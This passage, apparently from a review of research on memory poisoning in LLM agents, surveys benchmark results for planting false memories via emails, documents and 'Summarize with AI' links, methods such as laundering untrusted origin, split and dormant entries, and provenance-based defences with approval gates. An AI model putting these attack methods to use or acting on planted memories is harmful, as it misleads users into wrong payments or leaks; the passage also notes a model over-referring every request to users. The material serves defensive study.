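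The researchers ran the cases on OpenClaw and Hermes, both with the model GPT-OSS-120B and default settings. In the table, "later influence" is a share of successful writes only. The "whole chain" columns show the product of the two rates, which is the share of all cases in which the agent saved the false entry and later acted on it.

| Attack class | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: later influence | OpenClaw: whole chain | Hermes: written | Hermes: later influence | Hermes: whole chain |
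|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction to save | 18.3% | 44.2% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 86.3% | 36.8% |
| Instruction that waits for the user to agree to something | 67.9% | 13.8% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 92.8% | 70.5% |
| Claim repeated so that compaction keeps it | 45.1% | 11.3% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 69.9% | 59.5% |
| Plausible false fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 42.1% | 27.2% |
| False record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% | 26.0% |
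| Harmful step in a learned procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% | 36.0% |
| Average of the classes | 34.3% | 17.4% | 5.3% | 66.7% | 64.7% | 42.7% |

For an explicit instruction, the attack's end-to-end success rate is 0.1825 × 0.4423 ≈ 0.081 on OpenClaw and 0.4267 × 0.8633 ≈ 0.368 on Hermes, which is more than four times as high.

Both agents used the same model, so the model can't explain this gap. Dash and colleagues attribute it to the agents' memory policies. Hermes saves more freely, and its low size limit triggers compaction more often. It also starts each session with its saved entries already in the system prompt, whereas OpenClaw has to search for them. The difference is largest for plausible false facts, which Hermes saved about eight times as often as OpenClaw. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not change one policy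 at a time, so the test can't show how much of the gap comes from the rules for writing to memory and how much from other differences between the agents.

The rates could be quite different elsewhere. Other models may be more or less cautious than GPT-OSS-120B. In the email, Slack and web cases, the hostile text arrived in a block labelled as external data, and the agent was told to treat it as untrusted. Many real agents get no such warning. But the follow-up requests were always related to the false entry, so 64.7% is not the chance that any given later session goes wrong.

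False memories are even easier to plant in agents that save nearly everything. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, sent disguised emails and calendar invitations to assistants built on five memory systems, each run with four models. The assistants stored the malicious content about 98% of the time, and it later changed their behaviour about 60% of the time. Only Mem0 and ExpeL stored it less reliably, because they rewrite material before saving it and sometimes lost the harmful part.

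### Earlier attacks and their assumptions

The first research on these attacks assumed much more powerful attackers. *AgentPoison* (2024) assumed that the attacker could place entries directly in an agent's memory or knowledge base. An optimised trigger phrase in a later request then caused the search to return those entries. The attack worked on three agents without retraining the models, but few outsiders can write directly to an agent's store, let alone insert a trigger into someone else's request.

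*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) removed both requirements with an attack called MINJA. The attacker is an ordinary user who only asks the agent questions. These questions lead the agent to record faulty reasoning in its experience memory, and the runtime retrieves those records as examples when another user asks something similar. In a medical-records agent, a request about one patient could return another patient's data. Across three agents, the attack wrote its records 98.2% of the time and produced the intended wrong reasoning in 76.8% of later requests.

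Those results depend on a memory that many users share and that contains little else. The shopping and question-answering agents started with empty memories, and the medical agent with four records. Other users sent harmless queries during the attack, but none concerned the patient or product it targeted.

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (January 2026) retested MINJA on a medical-records agent. On GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 62% of the time when the memory started empty. When the memory started with six legitimate records, two of them about the targeted patient, success fell to about 6%. When the runtime then retrieved ten records per request instead of three, success rose to 38%, because more of the planted records reached the context. With a small Llama model, success likewise fell from 53% to zero, then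 rose to 27%.

This re-test was more realistic than the original in one respect but narrow in others. It used a single pair of patients and small, older models. Its search compared texts by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, whereas MINJA's original tests used embeddings. Dong and colleagues had also varied the amount of harmless traffic. Raising it from 25 to 100 queries reduced the attack's success rate from 68.9% to 31.1% on one medical database, but the rate stayed above 80% on another database and on a shopping site. Correct records on the same subject probably protect an agent better than a large number of unrelated ones. Extra correct texts had a similar effect in document collections. An agent would have no correct records about a supplier the company has never paid.

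*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested a much fuller memory. The study started with histories averaging 48 harmless sessions and about 500 messages, then planted one hostile text in a tool result and tracked its effect on later tasks in five memory systems. The history weakened the attack in every system. The agent carried out the attacker's aim in 5.3% of later tasks with Memora, 4.7% with A-MEM, 2.6% with Mem0, 1.5% with Graphiti and none with Letta. But each run contained many tasks, and the agent carried out the attacker's aim at least once in 45% of Memora's runs.

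Letta's result is surprising because, without the long history, it had been the most affected of the five. It loads its core memory in every session, so a hostile entry that got in still had influence after 30 more sessions. Yang and colleagues suggest that the entry was less likely to be promoted to the core when the memory was already full of other material. Always loading a memory is thus most dangerous when few other entries compete for a place in it.

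Stored entries are also not always retrieved. In tests without the long history, Graphiti stored some form of the hostile text in 98% of runs but returned it in only 33% of later sessions. Graphiti saves whole episodes, but its search returns short facts about relationships, which could omit the instruction.

The same tests showed that false memories spread within a store. An agent that acts on a false memory may save a record of what it did, and that record preserves the instruction. Depending on the system, 18% to 40% of the later sessions in which hostile content reappeared involved such records, and the share rose when the researchers refined the attack. Deleting the original note would therefore often leave a copy of the instruction in place.

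### Memories that lie dormant

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied false memories about the user that have no effect until a relevant request arrives. The attacker controls only a document that the user gives to the assistant. They used an automated search to develop a reusable attack and tested it on 700 pairs of documents and false memories. Of these memories, 500 concerned the user's preferences or beliefs and 200 concerned actions the agent should take. In the tests below, the model itself decided what to save.

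| Model | Saved: preferences and beliefs | Saved: agent actions | Acted on in a related agent task, once recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |

The models differed far more in what they saved than in how they used saved entries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually refused to save false instructions about its actions, but it followed 60% of those that the researchers put in its memory. Once an entry is saved, the model evidently has little basis for distinguishing it from something the user really said.

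The attack's success also depended heavily on the topic of the later request. When a separate model selected which memories to recall, it returned the false one for 90% to 98% of related requests but only 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. With all the stages combined, the attack succeeded in 41% to 74% of related conversations, depending on the model, and in 3% to 66% of related agent tasks. Its success rate for unrelated requests never exceeded 5%. A false account number would therefore rarely surface until the purchasing assistant prepared a payment to that supplier.

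These rates are much higher than OpenClaw's in MPBench, partly because the attack had been refined against language models. A simpler attack from earlier research succeeded less than 5% of the time in getting either GPT model to save a preference or belief, and never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. MPBench generated its cases from templates and didn't refine them this way, so it may understate what a persistent attacker could achieve. The software around the model also contributed, since GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories when the researchers ran it with a memory set-up modelled on Claude's or Gemini's.

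Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks by hand on the live websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi did so in 22. The researchers chose attacks that had already worked in simulation, so the counts aren't success rates for the products. They do confirm that the problem also occurs outside the simulation.

### Cases in deployed products

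The best evidence of people using these techniques outside research comes from marketing. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found about 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, meant to influence what an assistant remembered. Most were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, which contained both a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts also included a full sales pitch.

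The prompts all came from real businesses, including a security vendor, and ready-made website plugins had made the technique easy to adopt. The figure covers all attempts, whether or not they worked. Microsoft notes that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours reported earlier no longer worked in its own Copilot. The company's examples of harm, such as a finance chief signing a large contract on biased advice, are hypothetical.

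These links can get around an assistant's policy of distrusting instructions in documents and obeying only its user, because the hidden request arrives in the user's own input box. MPBench doesn't cover this route, because its attackers can't send messages as the user. Even an accurate record of the entry's source would probably list the user, who clicked the button without seeing the request. Users can look for such entries in assistants that list their saved memories, and Microsoft recommends deleting any they don't recognise.

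Researchers have planted memories in other commercial products. Dash and colleagues cite a February 2025 attack on Google's Gemini that used prompt injection and a delayed tool call, and an October 2025 attack on Amazon Bedrock by the security group Unit 42.

The MemoryTrap flaw in Claude Code was serious partly because the agent, like Hermes, loaded remembered text into the system prompt. Cisco reports that its researchers used it to make the agent give developers insecure, manipulated guidance. Cisco's Idan Habler describes in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) how a single poisoned entry can also spread to other users and to subagents, which a main agent starts to handle part of a task. Anthropic's fix gives memories less weight but does not check whether they are true.

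### Screening memories by content

An obvious defence is to check text for attacks before the agent saves anything from it. Dash and colleagues tested four detectors built for prompt injection. The best, PromptArmor, which uses a language model with 70 billion parameters, caught 67.7% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 1% of 2,997 harmless examples. The other three caught between 23% and 52%, and two of them flagged roughly half of the harmless examples.

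PromptArmor caught 84.4% of attacks that contained recognisable instructions or similar patterns, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary content, such as plausible false facts. Adapting it to memory attacks lowered its overall detection rate to 61.6%. Retraining a smaller detector, PIGuard, raised its detection rate for the plausible attacks from 18% to 47%, but made it slightly worse at recognising the obvious ones. A sentence giving a supplier's new account number looks the same whether the supplier or a forger wrote it, so there is a limit to how much better training on the wording can help.

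Even with a false alarm rate of 1%, only about 6% of PromptArmor's alarms would be correct if one in a thousand incoming documents contained an attack.

Another approach is to have a model score how trustworthy each candidate entry is. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues tried this in two runs with the same 101 attack queries. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 entries, including harmless ones, so the agent remembered nothing. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 entries, 54 of them poisoned, and gave all 82 a perfect score of 1.0. Changing the threshold could not have fixed the second run, because the harmful and harmless entries had identical scores. The system also lowers the trust of older entries over time, but that would not have separated them either. Newer models would probably be better judges, but a model's confidence in a statement would still not be evidence of where the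 statement came from.

A detector given narrow instructions can miss the same attack on other kinds of agents. Dong and colleagues gave GPT-4o instructions describing how MINJA works on medical records, and it flagged 261 of 270 malicious queries to the medical agents but none of those to the shopping and question-answering agents. A general instruction to look for anything risky worked to some degree on all the agents, but it caught only 53 of 135 malicious queries to the shopping agent and wrongly flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries on one medical database.

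Pulipaka and colleagues also tried instructing the assistant not to form memories from outside content. The simplest version stopped Gemini 3.1 Pro from saving any of the false preferences and beliefs, and cut the share Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved from 64.2% to 21.0%. It had little effect on the other four models, and GPT-5.4 still saved 96.8%. With an automatically optimised version, GPT-5.4 saved none, and the models could still save what users themselves asked them to remember. Kimi K2.6 saved only 6.2% with this version, but the share it saved rose to 64.6% when the researchers adapted the attack to the new instructions. Marking outside text as untrusted had equally uneven results.

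Detectors that examine a model's internal activity were more promising. Trained on 125 documents, they separated hostile from harmless documents with an AUROC above 0.95. But some filters for retrieved passages have had a high AUROC and still missed many hostile passages at the threshold in use.

### Harm that no single entry contains

All these checks work only if a dangerous entry looks dangerous when the agent saves it. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this holds, using a benchmark of 1,227 cases. In some cases, a single false entry causes the harm. In others, the attacker uses several entries that each look plausible, and the agent goes wrong only when it recalls them together. For example, three notes saved in different weeks could each contain an ordinary remark about a supplier's accounts, yet together lead the agent to pay the wrong account. In a third group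 of cases, the entries are harmless until a particular situation arises, such as preparing a monthly report.

The researchers tested ten models with three ways of organising memory. The table shows how often the agents behaved as the attacker intended.

| Defence | All cases | One false entry | Several entries together | Entry with a condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
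| Favouring reliable sources at recall | 52.4% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Consistency check before saving | 20.1% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Language-model judge before saving | 17.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Combination of several defences | 10.7% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

None of these defences reduced accuracy on clean tasks by more than a percentage point. The consistency check removed about 90% of the harm from single entries, but only slightly more than half of the harm from entries that work together and less than two-thirds of the harm from conditional entries.

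Gao and colleagues call this a structural blind spot, since a check before saving can't detect a combination or situation that doesn't exist yet. The blind spot seems to be only partial, since in their own figures these checks still stopped many of the split and conditional attacks, presumably because some entries contained a suspicious address or an odd instruction. An attacker who knew about the check could try to remove such clues, and adapting an attack in this way defeated the optimised instructions on Kimi K2.6.

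To find where the defences failed, the researchers removed the false entries from the recalled set and reran the same request. Under defences that act before saving, a false entry got through and caused the harm in 47% of the conditional cases, compared with 26% of the single-entry ones. Split attacks often failed because the search didn't return all the pieces at once. This happened in 39% of them, even though the pieces had entered the memory. When the search did return every piece, the attack succeeded 84% of the time. Agents with short recall lists therefore get some protection by accident, and may lose it if a developer lengthens the list to make the agent more helpful. The re-test of MINJA showed the same danger when the list grew from three records to ten.

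A check at recall can take the current request into account, which a check before saving cannot do. Torres and colleagues include a recall check in their defence, AM-Sentry. A language model drops recalled entries that are irrelevant to the request, contradict trusted information or contain instructions from an untrusted source. They report that AM-Sentry as a whole sharply reduced their attack's success while making the agents only slightly less useful. However, it judges entries one by one, so it is better suited to catching conditional entries than harm that an attacker has split across several notes.

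## Recording where a memory came from and limiting what it can trigger

The runtime can record that a remembered account number came through the supplier mailbox and that the employee never typed it, then check that record when the purchasing assistant proposes a payment. The origin matters because the number itself doesn't show whether it is forged. A defence based on origin lets the assistant remember most of what it reads but restricts what it may do as a result.

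The approach comes from information-flow control, a branch of computer security in which software labels data by trust or secrecy and uses the labels to control how data may move and combine. Its main rule for integrity, which goes back to a 1977 report by K. J. Biba, is that anything derived from untrusted input stays untrusted. Without exceptions, this rule would stop the assistant from ever paying into an account that a supplier had sent by email, even if the supplier really had changed banks. Endorsement allows exceptions by having a trusted person or system confirm a particular value, which the runtime then treats as trusted.

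### From label to payment

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, applies these ideas to agents in a system called TMA-NM. For the supplier's new account number, and with a final step that some other systems add, the procedure is as follows:

1. When the assistant saves the number, the runtime labels the note with the channel it came through: the user, a trusted tool, the agent itself or an outside source. The email's own claims don't affect the label.
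2. When the assistant writes a new note based on the email, such as a summary of the supplier's details, the runtime gives that note the lowest trust level of anything that went into it. It treats the output of a tool that received the number in the same way.
3. When the assistant proposes an action, the runtime considers the consequences. Answering a question can go ahead. For a payment, a change of settings or a message that sends data out, the runtime checks whether any untrusted memory suggested the critical value, here the account number.
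4. If one did, the runtime looks for at least two independent trusted sources for the same number, such as the finance department's supplier register and the bank's confirmation service. If it can't find them, it asks the employee, and it blocks the payment unless the employee approves.
5. If the employee confirms the number, the runtime saves it again as the employee's own statement, so the next payment to that supplier needs no question.

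TMA-NM leaves out the last step. Each user approval works once and covers one tool, value and amount, so nobody can reuse it or swap the account number between approval and payment. The gate makes no model call and takes about a microsecond.

### How an untrusted origin gets lost

An attacker who can't forge a label may still remove it. Louck calls this laundering and describes three ways to do it. The agent may summarise a hostile web page in its own words, so the note looks like the agent's own observation. A trusted tool may repeat the attacker's text in its output. Or the attacker may plant the same claim in several places, so the copies seem to confirm one another.

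Louck tested these routes on eight models from six vendors. Undefended agents carried out the attacker's action in 84% of direct attacks and 68% of laundered ones. A defence that scored the trustworthiness of the content stopped every direct attack but none of the laundered attacks that would otherwise have worked. TMA-NM had no failures in 192 runs of the direct attack or in 192 runs of each laundering route, which puts the true failure rate for each below about 2%. It also stopped all 1,152 attempts using four attacks published by other researchers, which had succeeded 38.2% of the time without a defence.

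Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, try to preserve the origin by recording each note's ancestry. Whoever writes an entry signs it, and the runtime adds it to a log from which nobody can silently delete anything. The runtime also records which earlier entries were in the context when the agent wrote the new one. Each of these links has a weight *w* between 0 and 1, an estimate of how much the earlier entry influenced the new one. Trust levels run from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), and a new entry *c* takes the worst level among its strongly linked parents *p*:

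trust(*c*) = max { trust(*p*) : *w*(*p*, *c*) > *τ* }.

The threshold *τ* keeps the runtime from treating a note as untrusted only because an unrelated email was in the context. However, a chain of rewrites can weaken the links until the label disappears. If the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later one has 70% of the weight before it, the fifth has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22. A threshold of 0.3 would preserve the label through four rewrites and lose it at the fifth. For chains of that length, Ouyang and Hou recommend a threshold of at most 0.10.

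If no link exceeds the threshold, MemLineage treats the entry as trusted. This favours the attacker, who only has to get the scoring model to rate the links low. Ouyang and Hou call the default conservative, but they acknowledge the risk and let operators reverse the default, which causes more false alarms.

Louck tested the stricter default on three models, using a simplified lineage defence rather than the MemLineage software. Laundering through summaries fell from 78% to zero. Laundering through a trusted tool still worked 74% of the time, and the defence blocked every legitimate action whose provenance was unclear. The criticism applies mainly to scored links, because MemLineage's simplest setting gives every retrieved entry a weight of 1 and so leaves no scores to manipulate. This setting is close to TMA-NM's rule, and it also labels many harmless notes untrusted.

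In its main test, MemLineage used this simple setting and stopped all three types of memory attack, while signatures alone stopped one. That test scripted the agent's behaviour, so the result confirms that the rules work as designed but doesn't estimate how often attacks would succeed. In a small test with a live model, GPT-5.3-Codex carried out the attacker's action in 5 of 20 undefended trials and in none with MemLineage, though with so few trials the true rate with MemLineage could be as high as 16%.

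MemLineage can also repair an action without asking anyone. If the agent proposes an account number from an email and a trusted bill lists a different one, the gate substitutes the number from the bill. On six banking tasks under attack, the agent completed five when the gate repaired actions and four when it only refused them. The researchers supplied the trusted bills themselves, and a company would need a reliable source of them.

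### Hiding untrusted text from the model

TMA-NM and MemLineage let the model read untrusted memories, so a planted note can still bias its answers, such as which supplier it recommends. Louck excludes such effects from TMA-NM's guarantee. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) keeps the text of untrusted memories away from the main model until someone approves it. A second model, which has no tools, searches those memories, and the main model receives only a handle, a reference such as "item 3" that contains none of the text.

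Before the main model can use item 3 in a payment, a gate displays the exact value, its source and the user's original request. Accepting the value creates a trusted copy for that tool and leaves the original untrusted. The main model can still plan and choose tools, but it never receives the untrusted content, so it can't follow instructions in it.

An approval in PerMIT remains valid for the same value and tool, so the employee isn't asked repeatedly. But the approval isn't tied to a purpose or to the other details of the action. Once the employee has approved the furniture supplier's account for the payment tool, the assistant could use that account to pay a different company's invoice without asking again. TMA-NM's single-use approvals prevent this but require another approval for each later payment that still depends on an untrusted value.

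### What the proofs cover

All three systems come with a theorem, and computers have checked two of them at least in part.

| | MemLineage | TMA-NM | PerMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it tracks | Who wrote each entry, and which earlier entries influenced it | The channel each entry came through, including for derived notes | The source of each value, and the tools for which the user approved it |
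| What the theorem says | An untrusted label survives a chain of notes if every link is above the threshold | No outside entry causes a consequential action without two independent trusted sources or the user's approval | Sensitive tools receive only values the user typed or approved, and untrusted text affects the agent only through what the gate displays |
| Type of proof | By hand | Computer-checked for a small model, with a partly manual extension | Computer-checked for one user and runs of any length |
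| Assumptions about the runtime | Nobody tampers with it or steals its keys, and the link weights are right | It identifies every channel correctly, and its trusted sources are independent | It labels sources correctly, never alters stored entries, and displays exactly what it will use |
| Assumptions about the user | The user's own requests are trustworthy | No attacker controls the approval channel | The user intends every approval |

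Louck used TLA+, a language for describing a system precisely enough that a program can check every state the system can reach. The model had three memory slots and at most two sessions, and it required two trusted sources. The program found a successful attack when the gate relied on content or on links that content could alter, and another when the runtime didn't record each entry's origin as it was written. With origin labels and the two-source rule, it found no attacks in 3,270 reachable states. Louck extends the result to any number of entries and sessions using an invariant, a property that every step preserves. The program checked each step in the small model, but Louck argued by hand that size makes no difference.

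Jiang and colleagues used Lean 4, a language for proofs that a computer can verify line by line. Their first theorem, Action Integrity, is the rule about sensitive tools. The second, Reasoning Integrity, compares two runs *ρ*₁ and *ρ*₂ in which the user types the same things but the untrusted memory differs. If DT is everything the gate displayed, including the decisions made there, and Beh is what the agent did, then

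DT(*ρ*₁) = DT(*ρ*₂) ⟹ Beh(*ρ*₁) = Beh(*ρ*₂).

Planted text can change the agent's behaviour only by changing something on the gate's record, where an auditor could find it. The proof assistant Lean checked the proof of this for the single-user core. The proofs for shared memory and for parts of batch processing are on paper only. The Lean files are available only on request.

No theorem here says that a value is true. If the employee approves a forged account number, the resulting payment satisfies Action Integrity.

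The theorems also describe models of the software, and an implementation can differ from its model. Jiang and colleagues found an example in a benchmark's implementation of another information-flow defence. When the agent searched its mail, one component marked the session as untrusted, but the component that checked outgoing mail read a separate record that was still set to "trusted". With the language model GLM-5, attacks succeeded in 2 of 20 cases in each of two memory configurations.

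TMA-NM's two-source rule similarly depends on its assumptions. No attack succeeded when Louck let the attacker control one trusted source, but 67% did when two independent sources were compromised. Requiring a third source brought the rate back to zero.

### Labels alone and labels with a gate

A simpler design would show the model each memory's label and rely on the model to be careful. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) compared this design with an enforced gate in tests run in November 2026. Six current models each worked as a back-office assistant over 60 simulated sessions, handling details such as payout accounts and billing contacts for 20 invented companies.

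In each run, the user stated 20 details directly, and another 15 legitimate details appeared only in outside documents. Outside documents also contained 30 planted items. Ten told the agent to send copies of material to an outside address, ten contradicted a value the user had given, and ten supplied a value the user had never given. A request that depended on the same detail followed 1 to 40 sessions later. Five runs gave 150 planted items per model, but some used the same text, so there were only 108 distinct documents.

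Motwani tested three conditions. In the first, memories had no labels. In the second, the model saw each memory's trust label and source, but the runtime enforced nothing. In the third, the runtime also stopped untrusted memories from starting actions, ranked the user's own values above all others, and required the user's confirmation before using an untrusted value in a real action. A simulated user approved every correct value and, by default, one planted value in ten. The table shows the share of planted items that later caused a wrong action.

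| Model | No defence | Labels only | Labels and gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Without a defence, most of the variation came from what the models saved. Llama saved something from all 108 planted documents. Claude Haiku 5.5 saved something from only six, but it also saved just three of eight legitimate payout accounts. A keyword filter on new memories made no difference for any model.

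Labels alone nearly eliminated the attacks on four models. In all 990 cases where a model had both a trusted and an untrusted entry and used one of them, it used the trusted one. The models differed when they had only untrusted entries and the request called for a real action. Claude Sonnet, Gemini and Claude Haiku never used the untrusted entry in 566 such cases, whereas GPT-6.1 Terra used it in 145 of 214 and Llama in 347 of 349. Labels therefore failed mostly where the attacker supplied information the user had never given, such as a new supplier's account.

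With the gate, attacks succeeded only after the simulated user approved a confirmation it should have refused. The gate added little security for models that already followed the labels. But a company can't be sure in advance how its model will handle labels, and an update could change that, so the gate is still worth using with a model that follows them.

### One exchange for each outside fact

The gate also has a cost when nobody is attacking. In separate runs without planted items, the share of requests that agents completed correctly without involving the user fell to 86% for every model. The figure is the same because the workload is the same. Each run had 15 legitimate outside details, and each detail required one exchange with the user the first time a real action depended on it. The runs had 105 scored requests, so the share needing an exchange was

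15 / 105 ≈ 14%.

After that exchange, the detail counted as the user's own statement, as in the last step of the procedure above. Across all models and runs, the simulated user had to supply a missing detail 354 times and never had to supply the same one twice in a run.

| Model | Completed without the user: no defence | Labels only | Labels and gate | With gate: completed after a prompt | With gate: model asked | With gate: detail missing |
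|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 93% | 86% | 10% | 0% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 75% | 86% | 0% | 12% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95% | 82% | 86% | 1% | 6% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 98% | 90% | 86% | 6% | 2% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 70% | 86% | 0% | 13% | 1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89% | 75% | 86% | 0% | 9% | 5% |

The models that followed the labels asked the user for the detail themselves. Llama proposed the untrusted value every time, so the runtime had to show a confirmation prompt. The prompt is probably less work for the user than a question, since it already shows the value and its source. With the models that followed the labels, labels without a gate made more work for the user than labels with one, because merging could make the user's earlier answers untrusted again and the models then repeated their questions.

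The 14% is specific to this workload, because the number of exchanges grows with the number of different outside facts the agent uses, regardless of how many requests it handles. If an assistant relied on the same 15 facts for 1,000 requests, only 1.5% of requests would need an exchange. An assistant that dealt with a new supplier in every request would need one almost every time.

In the test, Motwani's runtime marked everything the model wrote after reading an outside document in the same session as untrusted, even notes unrelated to that document, which probably raised the overhead. The outside facts never changed and the simulated user always knew the right answer immediately, which probably lowered it. The tasks were also synthetic, and the agents found memories by exact topic, whereas most real systems search by similarity.

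The planted texts were simple templates that weren't adapted to the defences. Motwani notes, citing Nasr and colleagues, that defences that looked strong against fixed attacks have often failed against adaptive ones. The gate's rules don't depend on wording, so an attacker who adapted to them would probably target the person answering the prompts.

Louck reports no loss of utility, which seems to contradict Motwani's result mostly because the two count utility differently. Louck's 100% covers legitimate actions that two trusted sources had confirmed. Every legitimate action that relied on outside information without such confirmation needed the user's approval, as in Motwani's test. When Louck removed the two-source rule, the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%. It is still unknown how often two independent sources exist for an ordinary business detail.

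### Filtering by origin at recall

A runtime can also use origin earlier, when it chooses which memories to give the model. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested this in Aegis, an open-source memory system that Karunanidhi's company develops. Aegis ranks memories by a weighted sum in which similarity to the question has weight *w*ₛ and trust has weight *w*ₜ. A memory from an internal channel has a trust value of 0.7, and one from an untrusted channel has a value of 0. If everything else is equal, the untrusted memory ranks higher only if its similarity advantage exceeds

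0.7 *w*ₜ / *w*ₛ.

At the default weights of 0.15 for trust and 0.60 for similarity, this margin is 0.175. The planted statements repeated the wording of the questions, which gave them an advantage of about 0.32 over the genuine evidence, so the default weighting barely helped. Accuracy on 120 questions was 85.0% with a clean memory. With planted statements, it was 30.0% without trust weighting and 31.7% with the default weighting.

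Karunanidhi then raised the trust weight to 0.35 and lowered the similarity weight to 0.45, which increased the margin to 0.544. Accuracy under attack rose to 47.5%, but the new weights excluded nearly everything from untrusted channels. In a further test without an attack, the genuine evidence had arrived through an untrusted channel. Accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2%, and the search didn't return the needed evidence for any question. In most cases the model at least said it didn't know.

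A purchasing assistant would have this problem constantly, because delivery dates and new contacts normally arrive by email. It could still tell the employee when the furniture is due if only its actions were gated, but with this ranking it would lose the date, and nobody would notice that a filter was responsible. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of the context that untrusted memories may occupy, instead of lowering their scores, but hasn't built or tested this. Motwani cites a similar result from Cerruti and colleagues, who found that filtering memories by source cut legitimate actions from 93% to 53%.

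*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) found that four memory defences had much smaller side effects in ordinary conversations with no attacks. None had a detectable effect on accuracy, although the test could easily have missed a change of one or two percentage points. The defences increased the number of tokens processed by 0% to 4.5%. An earlier version reported that one defence reduced accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, but about two-thirds of that drop came from running the defence and the baseline on different models.

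These results provide little evidence about the drawbacks of origin checks. One of the four defences checked where messages came from, but the conversations didn't record this, so it treated every message as the user's and never blocked anything. Bhowmik also didn't test any defence that acts just before the agent takes an action, the stage at which Motwani's 14% arises.

Bhowmik's study shows that measuring accuracy alone can miss a loss of information. A filter that judged each recalled memory without seeing the question withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions. In a sample of 50 withheld memories, a reviewer found good reason to distrust only two. Twenty-six of the others were relevant to the question, but a correct answer became wrong in only three of those cases.

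### Careless approval

Every gate that asks the user for approval depends on the user reading the prompt. Motwani varied how often a simulated user approved planted values. When the user approved none, no attack succeeded on any model. When the user approved half, 15.3% of attacks succeeded on Llama and 4.0% on GPT-6.1 Terra. No attacks succeeded at any approval rate on the three models that always declined untrusted values, because they never proposed one for the user to approve.

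The figure for Llama is roughly what you would expect from the gate's rules. The runtime blocked planted instructions and preferred the user's values over contradictory ones. That left mainly the items that supplied missing information, which were a third of the total. Approving half of those would let through about 17% of all items.

The study had no real users, so real approval rates could be higher or lower. Motwani cites a 2013 field study by Akhawe and Felt in which the share of people who clicked through browser security warnings varied widely and could be high. Mitchell and colleagues argue that frequent approval requests from agents wear down the attention users need to review them. With no attacker present, Llama raised about ten prompts per 100 requests, all for correct values, and an employee who has approved dozens of correct account numbers has little reason to examine the next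 one.

Telling the model to be more suspicious can make this worse. According to Motwani, Kwon found that instructing a model to distrust its memory prevented wrong decisions only because the model then referred every request to the user.

A language model could answer the prompts instead. Jiang and colleagues tried this on four main models, using either the agent's own model or one of two small models as the verifier, and no attack succeeded. But at most 10% of the attacks succeeded even when the gate accepted everything, so this was not a demanding test of the verifiers. The verifiers also rejected between 8% and 32% of harmless values, depending on the combination of models. The harmonic mean of Kimi K2.5's scores on seven kinds of ordinary task was 90% with ideal decisions at the gate, but 50% with one of the small verifiers.

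Asking the user an open question is safer than showing a value for approval only if the user finds the answer somewhere other than the email that supplied the value. As Motwani points out, a real user might read the planted value back from that email. For a changed bank account, the employee should call the supplier on a number the company had before the email arrived.

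## Merging, expiring and deleting memories

After the employee calls the furniture supplier and confirms its new account number, the runtime saves the number as the employee's own statement, but that record may later change. Between sessions, many runtimes have a model condense the stored notes and merge those on the same subject, and some delete notes after a set time. These routines affect which account number the assistant recalls when the next invoice arrives, and whether anyone can still tell where that number came from.

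### Why agents can't keep everything

Each recalled note takes up context, which costs money and leaves less room for the task. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) adds that irrelevant notes can crowd out current evidence, and that an old note can override a fresh observation because nothing marks the note as out of date. Two notes may also contradict each other, which leaves the model to pick one.

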